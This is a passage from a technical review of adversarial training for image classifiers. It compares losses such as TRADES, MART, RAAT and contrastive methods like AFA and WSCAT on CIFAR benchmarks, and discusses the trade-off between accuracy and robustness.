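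Training against larger attacks provides some of that one-point gain without changing the loss. When Gowal and colleagues trained the baseline against attacks 20% larger than those in the test, its robust accuracy rose to 51.81%, almost level with TRADES, with 83.60% clean accuracy. TRADES also improved, to 52.80%, when they trained it against attacks 10% larger, so a gap of about a point remained when the training data was CIFAR-10 alone. With the extra images, larger attacks hurt TRADES and helped the baseline a little.

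They also kept cross-entropy as the training loss but had the attack maximise the KL divergence instead. Clean accuracy rose to 88.21% and robust accuracy fell to 48.53%, a bigger shift than switching to TRADES produced. Papers usually change the loss and the attack together, so an effect credited to the loss may come partly from the attack. From the KL attack to the baseline to TRADES, robust accuracy rises and clean accuracy falls at each step, so the three networks look like points along one trade-off.

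### A 2026 comparison on CIFAR-100

Wang and colleagues compared RAAT with four older methods that they retrained in the same code, including Cons-AT, the consistency penalty that RAAT builds on. The figures below are for CIFAR-100 at 8/255, averaged over three runs. PGD-100 is PGD with 100 steps.

| Loss | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 PGD-100 | ResNet-18 AutoAttack | Wide ResNet clean | Wide ResNet AutoAttack |
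|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cross-entropy | 56.56% | 28.71% | 25.02% | 59.95% | 27.27% |
| TRADES | 55.39% | 29.28% | 24.51% | 59.51% | 27.71% |
| MART | 49.83% | 30.31% | 25.00% | 56.84% | 27.97% |
| Cons-AT | 58.53% | 29.13% | 25.39% | 60.84% | 27.74% |
| RAAT | 58.53% | 29.24% | 25.65% | 59.89% | 27.81% |
| RAAT++ | 53.12% | 31.11% | 25.32% | 58.30% | 28.52% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack differs by at most 1.3 points among the six losses on either network. The larger network adds 2.2 to 3.2 points for every loss. Clean accuracy varies far more among the losses, by 8.7 points on ResNet-18 and 4.0 on the Wide ResNet. For someone choosing a loss for CIFAR-100, the main consideration is therefore how much it reduces clean accuracy.

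MART is the worst on that measure. Its 1.6-point lead over the baseline under PGD-100 also disappears under AutoAttack. RAAT and Cons-AT beat the baseline on both measures with ResNet-18, though they differ from each other by no more than the variation between runs. TRADES is slightly behind the baseline on the small network and slightly ahead on the large one.

On CIFAR-10, the same experiments agree closely with those of Gowal and colleagues. TRADES gained 0.9 points of robust accuracy on both networks but lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy on ResNet-18 and 2.1 on the Wide ResNet. RAAT gained 1.2 points of robust accuracy on ResNet-18 and 0.8 on the Wide ResNet without losing any clean accuracy, the strongest result for a newer loss in these tables. However, RAAT's inventors ran the comparison, and most of the rival results in their wider tables come from other papers that used different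 training.

### Data, network size and training length

The experiments of Gowal and colleagues also let us compare the effect of the loss with that of other training choices. Each row below gives the effect, in percentage points, of one change to their CIFAR-10 baseline. The run with extra images also needed larger batches and longer training.

| Change to the baseline | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
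|---|---|---|
| TRADES | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| MART | −4.3 | +1.1 |
| Averaging the weights over the course of training | −0.2 | +1.4 |
| 46 layers instead of 28, and twice the width | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| 50 passes through the data instead of 200 | −6.0 | −3.6 |
| 400 passes instead of 200 | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| 500,000 extra images | +6.1 | +7.6 |

Extra images raised robust accuracy about seven times as much as TRADES did, and they also raised clean accuracy. But in a separate test, increasing the number of images from 500,000 to a million slightly lowered robust accuracy, probably because the added images were less like those in CIFAR-10.

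The best published results improved greatly while the loss stayed the same. All four networks below used TRADES.

| Network trained with TRADES | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers (Gowal and colleagues) | None | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| 70 layers, averaged weights, smoother activation function (Gowal and colleagues) | None | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| The same | Web images | 91.10% | 65.88% |
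| 94 layers (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used TRADES with β = 5 and varied the size of the network and the number and quality of synthetic training images. Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points and clean accuracy by 11 between the first row and the last. Robust accuracy has also improved without extra data. Huang (2023), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, reports a rise from 53.42% with early stopping to 60.07% with better data augmentation and 61.10% with a better architecture.

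In April 2026 the network of Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10. The runner-up, MeanSparse, is the same network with an extra component that suppresses small variations in its features. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the figure VanillaBench uses, but an attack adapted to the extra component lowers this to 73.10%. The RobustBench leader on CIFAR-100 had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy after training on 50 million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues took their training recipe, including the TRADES loss, from the CIFAR-100 leader's work.

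So the leading entries on both datasets are based on TRADES, a loss from 2019. This doesn't show that TRADES is the best loss, because the entries also differ from their rivals in data, architecture and computing power. For example, the leaderboards don't show how RAAT would perform with 300 million images.

### What robustness still costs

VanillaBench covers 186 robust models, and its fairest comparison uses only those that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture. On average, the robust models' accuracy was lower by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and by 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The gap was only 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 at the weaker $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Some robust models had extra training data, so adversarial training may reduce accuracy more when both networks train on the same data.

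Bunzel does not sort the models by loss, but combining the benchmark with the RAAT experiments gives a rough idea of how much accuracy the choice of loss can recover. The Wide ResNet in those experiments reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, 59.95% with adversarial cross-entropy, and 60.84% with the best of the other losses. The best loss therefore recovers less than one of the roughly 21 points lost with adversarial cross-entropy.

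### Losses that looked robust until someone attacked them harder

Some losses seemed to do far better than this, including adversarial logit pairing, which appeared to be a large advance on ImageNet. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran a longer attack on a network trained with this loss, and its accuracy fell below 1%. The loss surface around each image was bumpy, so a short gradient attack could get stuck before reaching any of the many adversarial examples within the perturbation budget.

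The max-Mahalanobis center loss failed for a different reason. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. Before training, they fix a centre $\mu_y$ for each class, with the centres as far apart as possible, and the loss is the squared distance between an image's features $z$ and the centre of its class:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|z - \mu_y\|_2^2.$$

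Tight, widely spaced clusters were meant to make it hard to push an image out of its cluster. But the usual attacks maximise cross-entropy, which works poorly against a network trained on distances. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) built an attack around the distances, and the accuracy of the version without adversarial training fell almost to zero. The version with adversarial training has held up better, but no better than the baseline. The 2020 leaderboard gives it 43.48%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues, who used a larger network.

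MART is a milder case. Gowal and colleagues trained a 70-layer network with it and measured 71.08% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD, but only 60.63% under their stronger attacks. The network is still robust, but less so than it appeared under PGD.

On the same 2020 leaderboard, every network that kept more than 90% clean accuracy without extra data had a robust accuracy below 37%, and for several it was close to zero. One of these networks, trained to cluster its features by class, had 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. A new loss that seems to avoid the trade-off is therefore suspect until someone has tested it with an attack designed specifically for it.

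### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

If no existing loss removes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, perhaps no loss can. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for this, using an artificial dataset in which the trade-off is provable.

Each input in their dataset has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature is $\eta y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03, each is nearly useless alone, but their average has the same sign as $y$ more than 99% of the time.

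An attacker who may change every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift the weak features from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that they point to the wrong label. The same budget is far too small to flip the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack. One with 99% clean accuracy has to do something else:

1. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. A classifier with a total error of 1% must get at least four-fifths of these right, which it can do only by trusting the weak features over the strong one.
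2. After the attack, an ordinary input looks exactly like one of these exceptions from the opposite class. The strong feature points one way and the weak features the other.
3. The classifier therefore gets at least four-fifths of the attacked ordinary inputs wrong, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

More generally, if the strong feature matches the label with probability $p$ and the clean error is $\delta$, robust accuracy cannot exceed $\delta p/(1-p)$. This limit holds for any loss function and any amount of data.

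Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs differ from the artificial dataset, where the attacker can turn an input into a typical member of the other class. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, or 54 intensity levels, and the attacker may change each pixel by only 8. When classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest example is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on those images. The paper concludes that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which either don't make the network smooth enough or don't carry its robustness over to new images.

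Their argument shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it from 50,000 training images. Looking up the nearest example in pixel space works badly on new photographs. Still, the experiments with extra data partly support them. Extra images raised clean and robust accuracy together by six points or more, which would not have happened if the conflict were entirely built into the task.

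Others have looked for the cause of the trade-off in the attack used for training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, stopped PGD soon after it found a misclassified image, so that training avoided the most extreme examples. They concluded that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy, but the 2020 leaderboard results do not support this. Their network has 84.52% clean and 53.51% robust accuracy, about the same as TRADES with the same architecture, while an ordinary Wide ResNet has 94.78% clean accuracy.

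Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) question the definition of robust error itself in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. The usual definition compares the prediction on the attacked image $x'$ with the label of the clean image $x$. If $p(x)$ is the true set of class probabilities for an image, the usual target and their replacement are

$$\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{x'} D\big(p(x')\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

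where $D$ is some measure of distance. Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.9, and a slightly blurrier version is a cat with probability 0.7. A network that gives exactly these probabilities has a positive error under the usual definition (a KL divergence of 0.12) and none under the new one. The usual definition penalises even a perfect model for tracking a real change in the image. Since nobody knows $p(x')$ for a real photograph, Pang, Lin and colleagues derive bounds that need only the clean label, and for this they replace KL with a distance based on squared differences.

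Their definition removes the conflict from the artificial dataset of Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues. After the attack in that dataset, almost all the evidence points to the other label, so a classifier that switches its answer is making the best possible guess. The same is true of the TRADES paper's example with switching labels. Whether errors should be counted this way depends on what should determine the label of an altered photograph. If a person still sees a horse, most users would want the network to answer "horse", however unusual the pixels are.

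In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images. A network that agreed with people on every image would therefore score about 90% on this benchmark. Their scaling laws also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. The best network scores 73.71%, so changed labels can explain some of its errors under attack, but not the 16-point gap between it and human performance.

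## How are contrastive losses used in adversarial training?

Unlike the losses covered so far, which score a network's predictions, contrastive losses score the encoder's features. They favor similar features for inputs that count as matching and different features for the rest. Most methods train the encoder with them first, then add a head, though some add a contrastive term to a loss like TRADES and train the whole network at once.

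### The standard contrastive loss

The usual contrastive loss needs no labels. SimCLR, a widely used framework for training image encoders this way, makes two random views of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The two views of an image count as matching, and all other views in the batch count as non-matching ("negatives"). A small network, the projection head, turns the encoder's features into a shorter vector $z$, and the loss compares these vectors. SimCLR discards the projection head after training.

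For a view $i$ whose match is $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and the constant $\tau$ is the temperature. The loss is called NT-Xent, short for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. It is the cross-entropy for picking out a view's match from all the other views, as if every image were its own class. In a batch of 512 images, each view has one match and 1,022 negatives.

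Suppose a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its match and of 0.1 and 0.0 to two other images. At a temperature of 0.5, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00. The match gets 73% of the total, so the loss is 0.31. An attacker who changes the similarities to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.0 cuts the match's share to 33% and raises the loss to 1.11. The attacker needs no label to do this, and so can use PGD to raise the loss on unlabelled images.

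A lower temperature makes the loss depend more on the closest negative example. At a temperature of 0.1, the same attack raises the loss from almost zero to 2.13.

### Using labels to choose the matches

If the image with a similarity of 0.1 shows the same kind of animal as the first, the standard loss still pushes the two apart. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, removed this conflict by counting every view from the same class as a match:

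$$\ell_i^{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $P(i)$ is the set of other views in the batch with the same label as $i$.

In the example, the supervised loss before the attack is 1.11, the average of 0.31 for the other view of the same image and 1.91 for the second animal. Raising the second animal's similarity from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the supervised loss to 0.77 but raises the label-free loss from 0.31 to 0.77. Minimizing the supervised loss therefore pulls these two images together, while minimizing the label-free loss pushes them apart.

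When Khosla and colleagues moved the average from outside the logarithm to inside it, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.7% to 67.4%. Their gradient formula suggests this is because averaging outside pulls equally towards every match, while averaging inside pulls mostly towards matches that are already close. In the example, the net pull towards the second animal (before dividing by the temperature) is 0.35 with the average outside and 0.02 with it inside, so the inside version does little to bring a scattered class together.

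Neither loss makes a network robust if training includes no attack. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images with the supervised loss. Its accuracy was 93.44% on clean images and 17.90% under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, but only 0.02% under AutoAttack. Labels seem to make contrastive training somewhat less fragile. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022), networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the supervised loss resisted attacks better than those trained with the label-free loss. The proposed explanation is that the label-free loss spreads images evenly through feature space without leaving gaps between classes, so a small change to the features more easily moves an image into another class.

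### RoCL and ACL attack the contrastive loss itself

Two methods from 2020, RoCL and ACL, added adversarial attacks to label-free contrastive training. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, which introduced ACL, argues that networks are fragile partly because a small change to the pixels can cause a large change in the features. The paper combines attacks with contrastive training because contrastive training already trains an encoder to keep its features stable when an image changes.

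One training step works as follows.

1. Make two random views of each image.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and run PGD on the views to raise the contrastive loss, so that their features move away from their match and towards other images.
3. Update the encoder to lower the contrastive loss with the attacked views included.

The methods differ in which views they match. RoCL treats the attacked view as an additional match for the clean views. The main version of ACL matches the two clean views with each other in one stream and the two attacked views with each other in another, then adds the two losses.

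The attacked image's relation to its clean version is not quite that of an ordinary match. If the encoder pulls the two together with full force, it also drags the clean features towards a place the attacker chose. Yu (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, therefore treats attacked views either as inferior matches, which pull more weakly, or as especially hard negatives. (InfoNCE is another name for this family of losses.)

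### AdvCL adds views and invented labels

Fan and colleagues saw two problems with attacking random views. An attacker at test time alters the whole image, but a random crop may contain only a small part of it, so the encoder trains against the wrong kind of attack. The loss also uses no class information, although the final task is classification. Their method, AdvCL, changes both the views and the labels.

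It keeps the two random views unattacked and adds an attacked copy of the full original image. It also adds a high-frequency view, which contains the edges and fine texture of the image. To make this view, AdvCL applies a Fourier transform, deletes everything within a distance of 8 from the centre of the spectrum, and transforms the rest back. Fan and colleagues chose it because fine detail helps networks generalise and because attackers tend to concentrate their changes there. Each of the four views then has the other three as matches:

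$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(\tau_1(x),\, \tau_2(x),\, x+\delta,\, x_h\big),$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the random changes that make the ordinary views and $x_h$ is the high-frequency view.

To replace the missing class labels, AdvCL clusters the training images with a separate pretrained encoder and uses the cluster numbers as labels in an added cross-entropy term. These images need no human labels, but in the experiments the encoder had learned from ImageNet, a far larger dataset than CIFAR-10, so AdvCL had information that RoCL and ACL did not. Using standard linear probing, Fan and colleagues report robust accuracy under AutoAttack about 3.4 points higher than that of earlier label-free methods on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

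### DeACL separates the two jobs

RoCL, ACL and AdvCL train one encoder to learn useful features and make them robust at the same time. DeACL (decoupled adversarial contrastive learning, 2022) splits this into two stages. It first trains an ordinary encoder with a contrastive loss and no attack. It then freezes that encoder and trains a second one to reproduce its features, including when the second encoder's input is attacked.

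This second stage is a form of distillation. The frozen encoder gives each image a fixed target, much as a label does in supervised adversarial training, so the loss being attacked no longer depends on the other images in the batch. Contrastive training usually needs large batches and many passes through the data, and DeACL avoids running PGD during that stage. However, the robust encoder can learn only the features that the frozen, non-robust encoder provides, and some of those may be impossible to make robust.

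### Why a clean contrastive loss can also help robustness

Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, trained an encoder without labels by adding the contrastive loss on clean views to the loss on attacked views, then trained a linear head on the encoder. Increasing the weight of the clean loss raised both clean and robust accuracy, whether they trained the head on clean or adversarial examples. In supervised adversarial training, by contrast, more weight on clean images usually reduces robustness, as with a lower β in TRADES.

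Their theory offers a reason. Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss of the best linear head under attack (they use the square root of cross-entropy), and let $L_{\text{con}}$ be the contrastive loss on clean images. They prove that

$$L_{\text{adv}} \le \sqrt{L_{\text{con}} + A}\; \Big(1 + \max_a \sqrt{D(q_a, q)}\Big).$$

$A$ is a correction that depends on the number of negatives. $D(q_a, q)$ measures how far an attack $a$ can move the distribution of features as a whole away from the clean distribution $q$. The argument has two parts:

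- A head's loss on attacked images cannot exceed its loss on clean images by more than a factor that depends on how far the features have moved. If the features have hardly moved, the head sees nearly the same data as before.
- A low contrastive loss means that images of a class already lie close together and apart from the others, so some linear head has a low loss on the clean images.

The bound multiplies a term for the clean contrastive loss by a term for how far an attack can move the features. Suppose the quantity under the first root is 1 and $D$ is 0.25. The bound is then $1 \times 1.5 = 1.5$. If better clean training reduces the first quantity to 0.64 and $D$ stays the same, the bound falls to 1.2. The attacker can still move the features as far as before, but the features start from a better arrangement.

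The theorem does not guarantee the result, because clean training could also teach the encoder fragile features, which would increase $D$ and cancel the benefit. The bound also assumes that matching images are independent examples of the same class, as in the supervised contrastive loss, but the experiments matched two views of one image. The theory is therefore better evidence that the two goals can be compatible than that they always are.

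Tran and colleagues' full method has two more components. One trains the encoder so that small changes to its weights do not raise the clean loss much. The other is a small network trained to distinguish clean features from attacked ones, while the encoder is trained to fool it. With standard linear probing on CIFAR-10, the full method had 85.08% clean accuracy and 38.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 76.35% and 34.23% for RoCL. The clean contrastive loss seems to account for most of the improvement. Without the two added components, clean accuracy was 84.44%, and robust accuracy under PGD was 40.91%, compared with 41.69% for the full method and 38.52% for RoCL. The paper reports robust accuracy without these components only under PGD, and RoCL may differ from the method in other ways.

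The same pattern holds for ACL, whose two-stream version already includes a contrastive loss on clean examples. Adding the new method to this version raised clean accuracy by only 0.7 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2 points.

### ASCL adds a supervised contrastive loss to adversarial training

If the encoder will classify images into known classes, the contrastive loss can use labels to determine which images to bring together. Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, first measured how adversarial cross-entropy changes distances in feature space. It moved images of the same class closer together, but also moved different classes closer together. Robust accuracy was higher when the ratio of the average distance within a class to the average distance between classes was lower.

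Their method, ASCL, tries to lower the ratio from both ends. In a simplified notation, its loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f(x'), y) + \lambda_1 \ell^{\text{sup}} + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

The contrastive term in ASCL's loss uses the attacked image in place of a random crop, so the encoder has to match each image with its own attacked version and with other images of its class. ASCL trains the encoder and the head together. Its loss also includes the KL penalty from TRADES, so a gain over adversarial cross-entropy might not come from the contrastive term.

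Bui and colleagues found that simply adding contrastive learning to adversarial training hardly improved robustness. They blamed the choice of negatives, because pushing apart images whose representations are already far apart, such as a shark and a dog, teaches the network nothing. Their method, ASCL, can restrict the negatives for a class to images that the network currently misclassifies as that class, such as a cat classified as a dog. One version also filters the matches, keeping only those that get the same predicted class. They report robustness comparable to the best defences on RobustBench at the time, using 42.8% of the matches and 6.3% of the negatives.

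The selection and the KL penalty may be essential. Park and colleagues tested a simpler combination of adversarial cross-entropy and a supervised contrastive loss on CIFAR-10. It reached 84.46% clean accuracy and 41.42% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 83.77% and 49.18% for adversarial cross-entropy alone.

A different method, also called ASCL, trains the encoder with an adversarial classification loss, a label-free contrastive loss and a supervised contrastive loss, each with its own attack. It then freezes the encoder and trains a new head with TRADES. It was tested on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

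| Loss | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cross-entropy | 84.48% | 44.05% | 40.07% |
| TRADES | 82.20% | 51.41% | 45.41% |
| ASCL (frozen encoder, new head) | 81.67% | 53.09% | 45.70% |

ASCL's lead over TRADES is 1.7 points under PGD but only 0.3 under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is half a point lower. Its lead over adversarial cross-entropy is much larger, but that baseline is weak. In *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022), a ResNet-18 trained with adversarial cross-entropy reached 52.2% under twenty-step PGD with almost the same clean accuracy, 83.7%. TRADES reached 54.3%, which is higher than ASCL's figure.

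### Adversarial Feature Alignment attacks a whole class at once

Bui and colleagues' ASCL uses the contrastive loss to train the network but still takes its attack from ordinary adversarial training. Park and colleagues wanted the attack to target the features too. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues had argued that image classes lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Park and colleagues reply that this separation is not enough, because images within a class can be even further apart. In CIFAR-10, some images of the same class differ by 1.0 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest difference possible and almost five times the smallest difference between classes. A test image can therefore lie nearest to a training image of the wrong class, and a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the $\ell_\infty$ distance between pixels gets about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images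 wrong.

The same failure appears in the features of trained networks. In a network trained with adversarial cross-entropy, replacing the head with a rule that copies the label of the nearest training image in feature space reduced accuracy only slightly, from 83.77% to 81.80% on clean images and from 49.18% to 47.82% under PGD. Most errors therefore seem to occur when an image's features are among those of another class.

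Adversarial Feature Alignment (AFA) trains the encoder against the attack that does this most effectively. Its loss looks like the supervised contrastive loss, but the image being compared is attacked and all the images it is compared with are clean:

$$\ell^{\text{AFA}}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z'_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z'_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}.$$

The vector $z'_i$ belongs to the attacked image, and $z_p$ and $z_k$ belong to clean ones. All the vectors have length 1, so the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity. Raising this loss moves the attacked image's vector away from its whole class and towards the other classes.

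Labels let this attack target misclassification more directly than the one in RoCL. An attack without labels can raise the loss by moving a picture of a dog towards other pictures of dogs, which would not make any classifier get it wrong. In the earlier example, part of the rise in the loss to 1.11 came from moving the image towards a second one. If both images show dogs, that part of the change does not help cause a misclassification, and training then pushes the two images apart.

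According to Park and colleagues, it is also important to keep the comparison images clean. If every image in the batch is attacked, the encoder learns to bring attacked images together but has no reliable signal for where the class belongs in the representation space.

The full objective is the clean supervised contrastive loss plus twice the AFA loss. Like TRADES, it has one term for accuracy on clean images and another for resistance to attack. After training the encoder this way, Park and colleagues freeze it and train a linear head on adversarial examples.

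### Does Adversarial Feature Alignment really beat TRADES?

Park and colleagues compared AFA with earlier losses on ResNet-18 networks, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The networks trained with AdvCL and Yu's A-InfoNCE were also fully fine-tuned with TRADES on the labelled images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
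|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cross-entropy | 83.77% | 49.18% | 38.15% | 57.69% | 25.78% | 14.57% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 86.49% | 46.29% | 34.70% | 62.61% | 21.34% | 13.64% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.84% | 51.23% | 40.03% | 57.04% | 28.25% | 15.58% |
| AdvCL | 80.24% | 53.93% | 41.08% | 58.40% | 29.86% | 16.83% |
| AdvCL with A-InfoNCE | 83.78% | 54.36% | 41.32% | 59.16% | 30.47% | 17.23% |
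| AFA | 91.01% | 57.77% | 52.05% | 66.14% | 29.97% | 19.02% |

On CIFAR-10, AFA beats TRADES with β = 6 by 10 points in clean accuracy and 12 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. If these gains held up, they would be far larger than those in the matched comparisons of TRADES, MART and RAAT, where the choice of loss changed robust accuracy by about one point.

Several things make it doubtful that AFA escapes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The baselines' accuracy drops about 11 points between PGD and AutoAttack, while that of the network of Mądry and colleagues dropped only three when Croce and Hein tested it. On CIFAR-100, Wang, Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial cross-entropy and measured 25.02% under AutoAttack, six points higher than AFA and over ten points higher than the baseline in this table. AFA's clean accuracy is still almost 10 points higher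 than that ResNet-18's, so on CIFAR-100 AFA looks more like a different balance between accuracy and robustness than a way to avoid the trade-off.

AFA also trained its encoder alone for 400 passes through the data, using three versions of every image, while the adversarial cross-entropy and TRADES networks were trained for 76 passes in total. Longer training doesn't necessarily help with those two losses, because the networks overfit, but the comparison still can't separate the effect of the AFA loss from the effects of the other differences in training.

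AFA's clean accuracy of 91% and 52% under AutoAttack, from an 18-layer network with no extra data, also call for a test with an attack designed for this method. Park and colleagues tried one that maximised the AFA loss. It fooled the network on 28.99% of images, compared with 42.23% for ordinary PGD. This is weak evidence for the defence, because an attack designed for a particular network should be at least as strong as a general one. They also report that AFA's accuracy improved when PGD had more steps. More steps should strengthen the attack or make no difference, so the improvement suggests that PGD was not optimising well. AutoAttack includes a method that needs no gradients, so the robustness is probably not entirely an illusion, but the true robust accuracy may well be lower than 52.05%.

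Another experiment in the same paper is probably the fairest test of the loss. Park and colleagues added the contrastive AFA objective, with a weight of 0.1, to a strong TRADES recipe for a 28-layer Wide ResNet trained with a million synthetic images. With equal batch size and training length, clean accuracy rose from 90.91% to 91.79%. Robust accuracy barely changed, rising from 64.18% to 64.31% under PGD and falling from 63.07% to 62.94% under AutoAttack.

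Some of AFA's other gains were measured only with PGD. On CIFAR-100 with the larger ResNet-50, AFA had 41.28% robust accuracy, compared with 28.92% for TRADES with β = 6. On a reduced version of ImageNet with broader classes, its lead was half a percentage point. PGD was also the only attack used in the experiment that isolates the benefit of comparing attacked images with clean ones. In that experiment, an ordinary supervised contrastive loss on adversarial examples alone reached 43.04% on CIFAR-10, while AFA reached 57.77%. These differences need stronger tests, because AFA gained much less on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack than its ResNet-50 result would suggest.

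### Contrastive training with few labels

Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, use a contrastive loss where only some images have labels. They focus on attacks that leave part of the misleading evidence intact. Suppose each digit in a dataset happens to have a certain colour and size. If the attack alters only the colour, the network can still rely on size and never has to learn the shape.

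Their method, WSCAT, adds a contrastive term to the attack and to the penalty in TRADES:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} \Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big) + \gamma\, \ell_{\text{con}}(z', z)\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this is TRADES. The contrastive term makes the attacker change the features as well as the prediction, so that the attacked image differs from its class in as many respects as possible. The matches are the images in the batch that the network currently assigns to the same class as $x$, so the contrastive term needs no true labels. A separate classifier predicts the missing labels for the cross-entropy term.

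Zhang, Wu and Yang trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with 4,000 labelled images on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on CIFAR-100, and treated the rest as unlabelled. WSCAT-sup is a version of WSCAT that uses only the labelled images. RST (robust self-training) is an older method that, like WSCAT, predicts the missing labels, but it has no contrastive term.

| Method | Images used | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
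|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Labelled only | 58.95% | 25.44% | 39.17% | 11.31% |
| WSCAT-sup | Labelled only | 62.82% | 30.00% | 39.12% | 13.08% |
| RST | All | 73.22% | 42.94% | 47.54% | 16.56% |
| WSCAT | All | 80.93% | 52.23% | 55.14% | 21.87% |

WSCAT's 27-point lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from the unlabelled images, which TRADES did not train on. With the labelled images alone, the contrastive term raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy rose by 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 and did not change on CIFAR-100. These gains hold under AutoAttack, but every method does poorly with so few labels, and the comparison includes no network trained with adversarial cross-entropy.

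WSCAT's lead over RST also has two causes, its contrastive attack and its more accurate guesses of the missing labels. To separate them, Zhang, Wu and Yang ran WSCAT with labels guessed by RST's method. They scored each network by the harmonic mean of its clean accuracy and its accuracy under four attacks, which a single low value pulls down sharply. On CIFAR-10, RST scored 49.2, WSCAT with the poorer labels 54.9, and the full method 59.4, so a little over half of the improvement remained when both methods guessed labels in the same way. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 20.9, 23.8 and 27.4, so better labels contributed slightly more than the contrastive attack did.

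## Do adversarially trained features transfer better than ordinary ones?

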